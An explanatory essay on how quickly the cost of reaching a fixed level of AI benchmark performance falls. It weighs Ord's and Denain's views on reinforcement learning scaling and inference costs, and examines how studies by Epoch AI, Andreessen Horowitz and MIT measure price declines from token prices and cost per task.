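# The falling cost of a fixed level of AI capability, and the limits of the evidence on reinforcement learning scaling

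## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A developer pays once to train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and then someone pays each time the model answers a request. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. For a fixed standard of answer, inference has generally become cheaper over time, though *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports published estimates of the decline ranging from less than 2x to 900x a year. Meanwhile, the newest models have tended to use more inference on the hardest work. How expensive advanced AI will be to use depends on which trend is stronger, and two writers have recently reached different conclusions.

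Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning (RL), the training method behind recent "reasoning" models, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer and costlier answers, and that more RL by itself adds little. He estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much RL computation to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference computation. In a later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he concluded that most future gains from this kind of training will therefore require deployment costs to rise by orders of magnitude.

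Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* He agreed that RL gains come largely with longer outputs, but he doubted that the resulting inference costs would stay high, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5–10x a year. He also thought the RL data were too limited to support strong conclusions and likely out of date, because RL methods have probably improved since OpenAI produced the charts that Ord used.

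The two agree on more than this suggests. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Ord had already estimated that the cost of a given AI result falls about 4x a year. Much of the dispute is about which buyer to consider. Someone who always needs the best model available faces the costs that worry Ord, while someone content with last year's best benefits from the falling prices Denain describes. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI described both trends in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, saying that a reasoning model does better the more one spends on running it and that any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Rising benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, from February 2026, Ord explained that he worries about exploding costs, which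 might barely show up on a test that ignores cost.

### Tokens and what they cost

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers that sell access to developers charge by the token, usually with one rate for input (what the user sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). They quote both rates per million tokens, so the cost of a request is

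cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000.

*EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on the analysis of brain recordings, uses this formula and lists public prices for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, costs $0.435 and $0.87. On GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2,000-token request with a 1,000-token answer costs one cent for the input and three cents for the output.

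Now suppose the model first writes 20,000 tokens of working. Providers commonly bill working as output; *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, records this in its price notes for Google's Gemini models. The request then costs 64 cents, sixteen times as much, although the price per token has not changed. Token prices alone don't show this increase, so cost per task (token prices multiplied by the tokens a model uses) needs to be measured separately.

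The same price per million tokens also does not buy exactly the same amount of text from every provider. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same passage can be split into different numbers of tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) measures this for Indian languages, where the cost of a conversation rises in proportion to the extra tokens the language needs. The effect on price comparisons is smaller for English text.

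### Training, and why its cost behaves differently

Models are trained in stages (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Post-training then refines its behaviour. This dispute concerns one part of post-training, RL on checkable answers, also known as RL from verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose solution a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. It makes many attempts, a program marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps of a good solution. RL compute is the computation used in this process.

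Models that go through enough of this training can make good use of a long chain of thought, the working they write before giving an answer. They are now usually called reasoning models, and OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model tends to score higher when it can write more, so a second way to improve results, after training has ended, is to let the model use more tokens or make more attempts on each problem. This is called inference scaling. Ord's log-x essay compares the choice to that of an employer, who can get better work by giving staff more years of training or more time on each task.

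The employer's costs differ greatly between those options. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and 64 cents per request to run, with no other costs. Training comes to 50 cents per request at a billion requests and 5 cents at ten billion. Inference stays at 64 cents per request, so its total rises from $640 million to $6.4 billion. (RL training also involves running the model a great deal, but the developer does this before release and pays for it once, so it counts as a training cost.) Ord says inference costs "can't be made up in volume", and Denain makes the same point. The 64 cents can fall over time as hardware, software and models improve.

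The number of available chips imposes the same constraint. Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the machines that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready.

A longer answer doesn't always cost more relative to human labor, though. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes reserving the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more as a fraction of what a human would cost. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a job that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's stays the same. Token counts for frontier models reflect both this effect and the one that concerns Ord, and the broader definition of inference scaling used here includes both.

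### Benchmarks and "the same capability"

To say that a capability has become cheaper, researchers have to compare prices at the same level of capability. They measure that level with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Ord's central example uses AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen score.

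That definition uses the lowest cost, but many buyers evidently pay more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that this gap persisted, perhaps because buyers value things the benchmark doesn't measure. Benchmarks can also overstate how capable a cheap model is. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's outputs, and Denain concedes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Some models may also have been trained on the test questions. Models with equal scores therefore aren't necessarily equally useful, and the falling cost of a fixed score may overstate how much the cost of real work has fallen.

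### Logarithmic axes and rates of change

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences, as they would on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so 100x is two orders of magnitude and 10,000x is four.

Charts of AI performance often put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the score on an ordinary vertical one. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required, even though progress looks steady. If a score rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 50% takes 100 times as much compute. If the line is half as steep, at 7.5 points per tenfold increase, the same 30 points take 10,000 times as much. Halving the slope squares the multiple, which is how Ord's large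 figure arises.

An improved method may shift such a line to the left, so that every score costs, for example, a third of what it did. It may instead make the line steeper, which shrinks the multiple needed for each further gain and so saves far more over many gains. A fall in the cost of a fixed capability shows the leftward shift at only one score. It gives no information about the slope, so Denain could be right about falling costs whether or not Ord is right about RL.

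Scores can't keep rising in a straight line, because they stop at 100%. The full curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Analysts often straighten it with the logit, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the score and its shortfall from 100%. That ratio is 1 to 1 for a score of 50%, 4 to 1 for 80% and about 16 to 1 for 94%. Going from 50% to 80% and going from 80% to 94% each multiply the ratio by about 4, so the two steps are about the same size on the logit scale.

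Studies of falling prices report their results in several units. The simplest is the yearly factor, F, the number by which the price is divided each year. If F is 10, or 10x a year, something that costs $100 today costs $10 in a year.

- The percentage fall is 1 − 1/F, which gives 1 − 0.1, or 90%.
- The log rate is the natural logarithm of F, which gives 2.30. To go back, raise e (about 2.718) to that power.
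- The halving time in months is 12 × 0.693 ÷ the log rate, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This gives about 3.6 months.

| Yearly factor | Fall in one year | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67x | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| 2x | 50% | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 5x | 80% | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 10x | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 100x | 99% | 4.61 | 1.8 months |
| 900x | 99.9% | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

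Percentages are the easiest of these to misread, because a 99% fall looks close to a 90% fall but leaves a price only one tenth as high. The period also matters. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* puts the fall in the cost of GPT-4-class capability at around 90% over its first 16 months on the market. That is a factor of ten over the 16 months, or about 5.6x a year.

Log rates are less intuitive than annual factors, but they can be added instead of multiplied. Ord's log-x essay combines a 3x annual gain from better algorithms with a 1.4x gain from cheaper computation to get a rate of about 4x a year (3 × 1.4 is 4.2, and in logs 1.10 + 0.34 is 1.44). He applied the rate to an early version of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would do for $3. That 1,000x gap would take about five years to close at 4x a year, three years at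 10x, and more than thirteen at 1.67x. A forecast of when AI will undercut human labour on some task can therefore depend almost entirely on which published rate the forecaster picks.

### Posted price, price paid and cost of supply

All of this arithmetic needs a price to start from, and "the price of AI" can mean at least three different things.

The posted price is the one on the provider's website. Nearly all the public evidence uses it because outsiders can look it up and archives preserve its history. A single model can have several posted prices. The price list in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a price of $2.50 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.25 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. A user whose automated system repeatedly sends the same long document may therefore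 pay far less than the headline rate. Prices can also vary by time of day, and one provider in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* halves its price outside peak hours.

Large customers may pay less still. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Zhu lists batch tiers (a lower rate for work that can wait), committed-use discounts and enterprise agreements among the reasons that transaction prices fall below list prices, and notes that the public record does not show them. The prices large customers pay may therefore have fallen faster or more slowly than posted prices, depending on whether discounts have grown or shrunk, which nobody outside the companies knows.

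The provider's own cost can be higher or lower than the price it charges. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for servers, was minus 94% in 2024, according to a report that The Decoder relays in *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The company was therefore spending about $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales. Citing Anthropic's share prospectus, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.29 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier.

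So the cost of serving a dollar's worth of sales fell sixfold within twelve months. If Anthropic's prices and product mix had stayed the same, a price index would not have changed. However, this does not show that the cost of a token fell sixfold. The figures cover the whole company, including subscriptions, and the filing attributes the rise in revenue per dollar of compute to surging demand on capacity that Anthropic had bought well in advance. Using more of that capacity lowers the cost per request even without technical progress.

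The difference matters to the dispute because Ord reasons about computation and tokens, which determine a provider's costs, while Denain's example of a 3x fall over eight months on a hard mathematics benchmark uses the price customers pay per output token. A provider that widens its margin can hide a fall in its costs, and one that sells at a loss, as Anthropic did in 2024, can charge less than its technology yet justifies.

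## Token prices at a fixed benchmark score

The best-known estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper start from posted prices per token. They all use some version of the threshold method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, usually the score of some well-known model.
2. List the models that reach that score, with each one's price per million tokens and the date on which that price became available.
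3. Go through the list in date order and keep a model only if it costs less than every model before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices. Its slope gives the yearly factor.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, can serve as a worked example. It scored 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's published dataset has seven prices left after the first three steps.

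| Date | Cheapest model at or above 64.8% | Price per million tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | 64.8% |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | 68% |
| Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer version) | $0.75 | 68% |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 71% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 79% |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 71% |
| Oct 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 75% |

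The first price is about 286 times the last. *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports the same two prices as a more than 280-fold reduction "in approximately 18 months". But November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months, which makes the fall about 19x a year, whereas 18 months would make it about 43x. Step 4 gives a slightly lower figure, about 16x, because its line is fitted to all seven prices and starts at about $10 rather than $20.

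The method is biased in both directions. It overstates the decline because step 3 leaves out any pause until a cheaper model appears. Epoch's data run to February 2025 but contain no cheaper model at this level after October 2024. Counting those four months lowers the rate of decline between the first and last prices to about 13x a year. The method also understates the decline because it doesn't account for later models scoring higher than required. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, for example, beat GPT-3.5 by ten points.

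### An investor's estimate of 10x a year

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, published Guido Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* in November 2024. The article estimated that the cost of a model of equivalent performance was falling by a factor of 10 every year. Appenzeller took MMLU scores from developers and outside evaluators, found old prices in the Internet Archive, and averaged the input and output prices. To keep the search simple, he considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Llama).

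Appenzeller tracked the price of two benchmark scores, 42% and 83%. When GPT-3 became publicly accessible in November 2021, it was the only model that scored 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a fall of 1,000x, or 10x a year. No model had reached 83% before GPT-4 in March 2023. The price of that score fell about 62x over the next 20 months, or about 12x a year.

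Appenzeller has an interest in persuading founders that AI is getting cheap, because he invests in AI companies, but anyone can check his arithmetic. Epoch's list of prices for almost the same MMLU score (43.9%, GPT-3's score in its data) gives a price decline of about 12x a year. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers can easily train on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, that he might have missed cheaper models, and that the decline could slow. The estimate is fairly reliable as a record of past prices, but it covers a single benchmark and a period that ended just as reasoning models were arriving.

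### Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method much more widely in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, published in March 2025. They used six benchmarks:

- MMLU
- GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions
- MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems
- MATH level 5, a harder set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a coding test
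- Chatbot Arena, where human judges compare the answers of two chatbots and the results produce a rating for each model

On each benchmark, they set a threshold every time a new model beat all earlier ones. They kept only trends with at least four prices, which left 21 trends. To get one price per model, they averaged its input and output prices, giving input three times the weight of output. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 for input and $60 for output, so its price in the data is $37.50. Appenzeller's simple average would have been $45.

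The rates of decline ranged from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Epoch's headline example was the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell 40x a year. That price fell very unevenly, from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, and then by only one more cent over the following seven months.

The level was also low. GPT-4 scored 33% on a test with four possible answers per question, where guessing gets about 25%. (Epoch had no GPQA score for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched the version released three months later.) The 40x is therefore how fast the price fell for doing somewhat better than chance on hard science questions. The price of answering them reliably may have fallen at a quite different rate.

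Epoch's table of prices ends on 5 February 2025. In his talk that May, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at such a rapid rate. In December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described the result more modestly, as a drop of more than 10x between April 2023 and March 2025. Stanford has apparently not returned to the subject either, since the contents of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the same chapter a year later, include no section on inference prices.

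### Why the range is so wide

A range of 9x to 900x looks like a finding about different kinds of work, and the words "unequally across tasks" in Epoch's title encourage that reading. But most of the range appears within a single benchmark. These are Epoch's four trends for GPQA Diamond, with the rates worked out from its fitted prices:

| Score required | Model that set it | Prices in the trend | Period | Yearly factor |
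|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Dec 2024 | 40x |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | Nov 2023 to Dec 2024 | 47x |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | May 2024 to Dec 2024 | 870x |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | Jun 2024 to Feb 2025 | 250x |

Raising the required score from 50% to 53% increases the rate from 47x to 870x, which Epoch rounds to 900x. That three-point difference is about equal to the standard error Epoch gives for its own GPQA results. Most of its other scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. When both had tested the same model, their results differed by an average of 2.9 points.

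The 900x trend consists of GPT-4o at $7.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, at $0.12. No buyer saw a 900-fold fall. The price fell about 60-fold in seven months, and the larger number is what that pace would amount to over a full year. Phi 4 qualified with a score of exactly 53%. With one point less it would have dropped out, and the next models to qualify would have produced a rate of about 150x. Four points say very little about a slope in any case: a conventional 95% confidence interval around this one is wide enough to include no fall at all. (Prices clearly did fall. The interval treats the points as a random sample, which a list of record-low prices isn't.)

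The slow end of the range is nearly as sensitive to the threshold. On MMLU, raising the threshold from GPT-3.5's 64.8% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68% cuts the rate of price decline from about 16x to about 9x. The only change is that the higher threshold excludes GPT-3.5, which was priced at $20. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of that price about three months later.

The steepest rates mostly come from the newest and shortest series. All five trends that begin in 2024 show falls of about 180x a year or more, while the longest, for GPT-3's level on MMLU, covers almost three years and shows a fall of about 12x a year. One sharp price cut raises the estimated rate much more in a seven-month series than in a three-year one. The study's minimum of four prices per trend probably adds to the effect. A level first reached in mid-2024 could be included only if the record-low price had dropped at least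 three times by early 2025, so levels where prices fell less often are missing.

Epoch's explanation is instead that the decline really did speed up. When Cottier and his colleagues removed all the prices from before January 2024, the median rose from 50x to 200x a year. The rates also rose overall at levels that models had reached before 2024, so the arrival of newer levels can't fully explain the increase. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is hard to judge because removing the earlier prices also shortens every series to thirteen months at most. For GPT-3.5's level on MMLU, the 2024 prices alone give about 23x a year, compared with 16x for the whole series.

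Competition may account for part of the speed-up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that prices around May 2024 did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and suggested that cheap open models had pushed down the prices of later proprietary models. Among open-licence models alone, prices fell much less, and the declines varied less between levels of quality. If a burst of competition caused the steepest declines, forecasters shouldn't expect prices to fall that fast every year.

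The median of 50x also warrants some caution. The 21 trends share just 36 distinct prices, and nine of the trends end with Phi 4, so they are much less informative than 21 separate measurements would be.

### Price per token and the number of tokens

Cottier and his colleagues left reasoning models out, since a comparison on price per token would flatter them. For six trends they also checked the total cost of running the benchmark, and found that it had fallen at similar rates. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400x a year and the cost of the evaluation 200x. (Epoch used its own evaluation results for this check, which is presumably why the 400x differs from the 250x in the table above.)

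That is reassuring about the older models, but it doesn't help much with the dispute between Ord and Denain, which is about models that reason at length. For those models, token prices can mislead in either direction. As Appenzeller pointed out, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1, the same price as GPT-3 at launch. But o1 wrote many more tokens per answer. In Denain's example of a 3x fall in eight months, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million. The total cost fell even though each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much. Step 3 of the threshold method would have excluded GPT-5.2 because its tokens were too expensive. Researchers can avoid both errors by counting the tokens, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) does.

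### Models that do better on tests than elsewhere

The method also assumes that benchmark scores measure capability accurately. It overstates the price decline if the later, cheaper models have inflated scores and the model that set the threshold does not, though equal inflation by every developer would hardly change the rate. Epoch AI warned that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident or use knowledge of a benchmark to guide training. It said the second practice seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the steepest declines begin.

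In Epoch's data, Phi 4 matches or beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and on both sets of mathematics problems, but on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, it falls short of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. This doesn't prove that Microsoft trained Phi 4 on test questions, since a model can be good at mathematics and still give answers that people like less. But the 900x figure depends on treating Phi 4 and GPT-4o as equivalent, and a buyer who switched from GPT-4o to Phi 4 because of the exam scores might well have been disappointed.

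Test-taking skill can't explain all of the decline, though. Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key, so developers can't raise its ratings by training models on memorised questions, and Phi 4 sets none of its record-low prices. Prices still fall by about 10x to about 240x a year across its four trends. Developers can tune models to please human judges, so its ratings are imperfect too.

Denain chose not to rely on the study. In a footnote to his reply to Ord, written for Epoch AI, he said that it "isn't ideal evidence" because it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs have real value, and because it is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers optimising for benchmarks. His own estimate of very roughly 5–10x a year is at or below the slowest of the study's 21 trends.

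## The cost of completing tasks at a fixed score

Comparing models by cost per task instead of price per token fixes the most obvious fault in the threshold method. The change in cost per task is a product of two ratios:

change in cost per task = change in price per token × change in tokens per task.

Token count and price per token often move in opposite directions, as in Denain's FrontierMath example for Epoch AI. He compared OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, at high reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers), with GPT-5.2 in December, at low effort. The token count fell 8.6-fold, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

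A 3x fall in eight months is about 5x a year (3^(12/8) ≈ 5.2). Denain rounded his figure, and a fall of 2.5x to 3.5x would be about 4x to 6.5x a year. He also compared two models from one company, and neither was necessarily the cheapest way to reach 27% at the time, so the lowest available price may have fallen faster or more slowly. The example is therefore weak support for his general estimate of 5–10x a year.

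### The cost of a correct answer

The cost of a benchmark run includes the money a model spends on wrong answers. In 2025 Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed a measure, cost-of-pass, that charges each model for its failures. It is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds.

Suppose one model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while another costs 60 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. A correct answer costs 40 cents on average from the first model and 67 cents from the second. A required score of 50% would exclude the first model, even though its correct answers cost less. Cost-of-pass doesn't use a required score, so it avoids the problem that changing that score by three points can transform the result.

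Cost-of-pass assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost, which is realistic for code with a good set of tests but not for legal advice. It also assumes that repeated attempts have a real chance of success. If a model cannot solve a problem at all, its cost-of-pass is infinite, however low its price.

In *The Price of Progress*, Erol and colleagues found that cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 and 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems. After two years at those rates, correct answers that initially cost $1,000 would cost $1.67 on MATH-500 and $96 on AIME. Both tests consist of short-answer mathematics problems, so the rate of decline varies even within one subject. The paper dates from the spring of 2025, before most of today's reasoning models existed.

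### A regression on 93 models

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (updated March 2026), measures the trend with far more models. They took token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark results, then multiplied the token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each benchmark.

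The study covers GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME), and SWE-bench Verified, on which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The GPQA sample contains 138 prices for 93 models, while the SWE-bench sample contains only 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error.

The coefficient b measures how much more a higher score costs at any one date, and c measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. That cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. On GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, so the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 a year.

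Unlike the threshold method, the regression accounts for a later model scoring higher than an earlier one, but it assumes that the cost of reaching a given score falls at the same rate for every score.

In their main results, Gundlach and colleagues kept only models on the cost frontier, dropping any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. These are the yearly factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

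| Benchmark | Cost-frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) |

The paper summarises its main results as a 5–10x fall in cost per year. The range for SWE-bench includes factors below 1, which mean that costs rose, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate rise to a very steep fall. This uncertainty is unfortunate because fixing bugs, which SWE-bench tests, is much closer to paid work than answering multiple-choice questions.

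The rates Gundlach and colleagues found are far below the median of 50x that Cottier and colleagues found in token prices. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap: they counted tokens, they included many more models, and they left out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason doesn't fit Cottier's data, in which prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The first two reasons are better explanations, as is Gundlach's method, which doesn't start a new trend each time a model sets a record.

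### How the choice of models and method affects the rate

Keeping only models that beat earlier ones could produce a decline in price even if the technology did not improve. Suppose one new model of the same quality appears each month, at a price drawn at random on a logarithmic scale between $1 and $100. The first model would typically cost about $10. The cheapest of the first twelve would typically cost about $1.40, so the lowest price would fall about sevenfold within the year by chance alone.

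The saving in this example is real, and someone who only wants to know what last year's capability costs today can ignore how it arose. The source matters for forecasting, because price declines that come from a growing choice of models get smaller as the choice grows. Here, another twelve models would bring the lowest price down only to about $1.20.

Without the filter, when all models are included, costs fall more slowly on all three benchmarks. The difference is largest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On GPQA Diamond, their yearly factor drops from 4.6x to 1.2x, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4 that includes the possibility of no decline. Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that developers design many models for speed or for other kinds of work, so their cost on one benchmark is a poor guide to progress. That is plausible, and buyers can avoid overpriced models.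 But the unfiltered figures are a reason to be cautious about treating 5–10x as the pace of the technology itself.

The regression also counted each new price for a model as a separate observation, although the model's score and token count stayed the same. The standard confidence interval calculation treats these observations as independent. If the 45 repeat prices on GPQA Diamond added no information, the interval for the main estimate would widen to roughly 2x to 14x. The authors also left out price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. This biases the estimate towards a faster fall, though probably not by much.

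There is an opposite bias too, and it may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues also ran a regression that predicts a model's score from its date and cost. For cost-frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the result was

logit(score) = constant + 0.68 × years + 0.57 × log(cost).

At a constant score, cost falls by a factor of about 16 each year (0.68 ÷ 0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten). The same calculation gives a factor of about 29 for the mock AIME. Both figures assume that the logarithm of cost is in base 10, the reading that fits the paper's other results. These rates are about three times as high as the published ones, although both sets are based on the same models and prices.

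The two regressions disagree because no model lies exactly on the fitted line. Predicting cost from score treats the scatter as noise in costs, while predicting score from cost treats it as noise in scores. Costs and scores both contain noise, so the best estimate probably lies between the two results. On the two benchmarks with enough data, any yearly fall from about 4x to 30x is defensible, a much wider range than "5–10x".

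### Faster declines at higher scores

The cost of reaching a given score falls at very different rates for different scores, so it is wrong to assume a single rate. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond into bands of scores and fitted each band separately, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band and only 1.7 for the lowest. At those rates, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in two years if it needed a score in the top band, and about $350 if it needed only a score in the bottom band. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where the cost dropped suddenly rather than at a steady rate.

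They suggest that developers may have found better ways to make highly capable models small and efficient. The difference may instead be between new and old capabilities. Models reached the top band only recently, so its history covers mostly the period just after a capability appears, when its price is highest and rivals have the most room to undercut it. Models reached the scores in the bottom band long ago. If this explanation is correct, the current 31x rate of decline will slow as the top band ages.

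The distinction matters for Denain's argument. If hard tasks always get cheaper faster, the high costs that worry Ord will quickly disappear at each new level. But if costs fall rapidly only in the early months, a buyer gets one large saving and then a much slower decline. Telling which is true requires tracking the cost of reaching the same score over time, as Epoch AI's latest study does.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13x a year

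Roodman and Emberson (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. That compounds to a 13-fold drop a year, somewhat above the range Denain had given seven months earlier.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the study's five benchmarks: OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath (levels 1 to 3), GPQA Diamond, Chess Puzzles, and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each date, Roodman and Emberson found the cheapest model that could reach each score, accounting for the number of tokens it used. Their figure therefore applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score.

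They also adjusted scores for guessing. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 75% in their data means three quarters of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to 100%, or 81.25% correct answers (25 + 0.75 × 75). That is far more demanding than GPT-4's 33%, the score behind Epoch's earlier headline figure of 40x a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, illustrate the trend at that level. They estimate that OpenAI's o3, which they date to 31 January 2025, could reach it for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched it for $0.0004, a fall of 725x. (OpenAI actually released the smaller o3-mini on that January day and the full o3 in April, so either the name or the date seems to be slightly off.)

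The example is far from typical. A 725x fall over 18 months is about 80x a year, six times the study's average rate. Much of the fall may be due to OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of Luna on 30 July 2026, reported in its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The date fits "just under 18 months" almost exactly. If the $0.0004 reflects the new price, Luna cost five times as much before the cut, and the fall up to that point was about 145x.

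Across the five benchmarks the rates are much closer together than in Epoch's 2025 study. Costs fell 7–10x a year on the game puzzles and 16–19x on the mathematics problems. The age of the capability made a larger difference:

| Time since a model first reached the score | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 66% | 75x |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7x |

If the rate slows steadily between those points, a task that costs $1,000 when AI first manages it will cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. Most of the saving in dollars comes in the first few months, so waiting a year captures nearly all of it, but people who always need the newest capability don't benefit. On this evidence, Denain is right that a particular capability doesn't stay expensive for long, at least for capabilities that benchmarks test.

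The pattern also makes it more likely that the gap between Gundlach's bands reflects age, at least in part. But Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the early drop is pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The report did not test this explanation, according to Pplware. Even without a premium, the growing choice of models would produce a fast fall followed by a slow one.

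### How far the 13x can be trusted

Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact, and they give no confidence interval for the 13x estimate. The spread between benchmarks, from 7x to 19x, roughly shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of benchmark. It probably understates the uncertainty, since all five benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers and none requires a model to complete a long piece of work.

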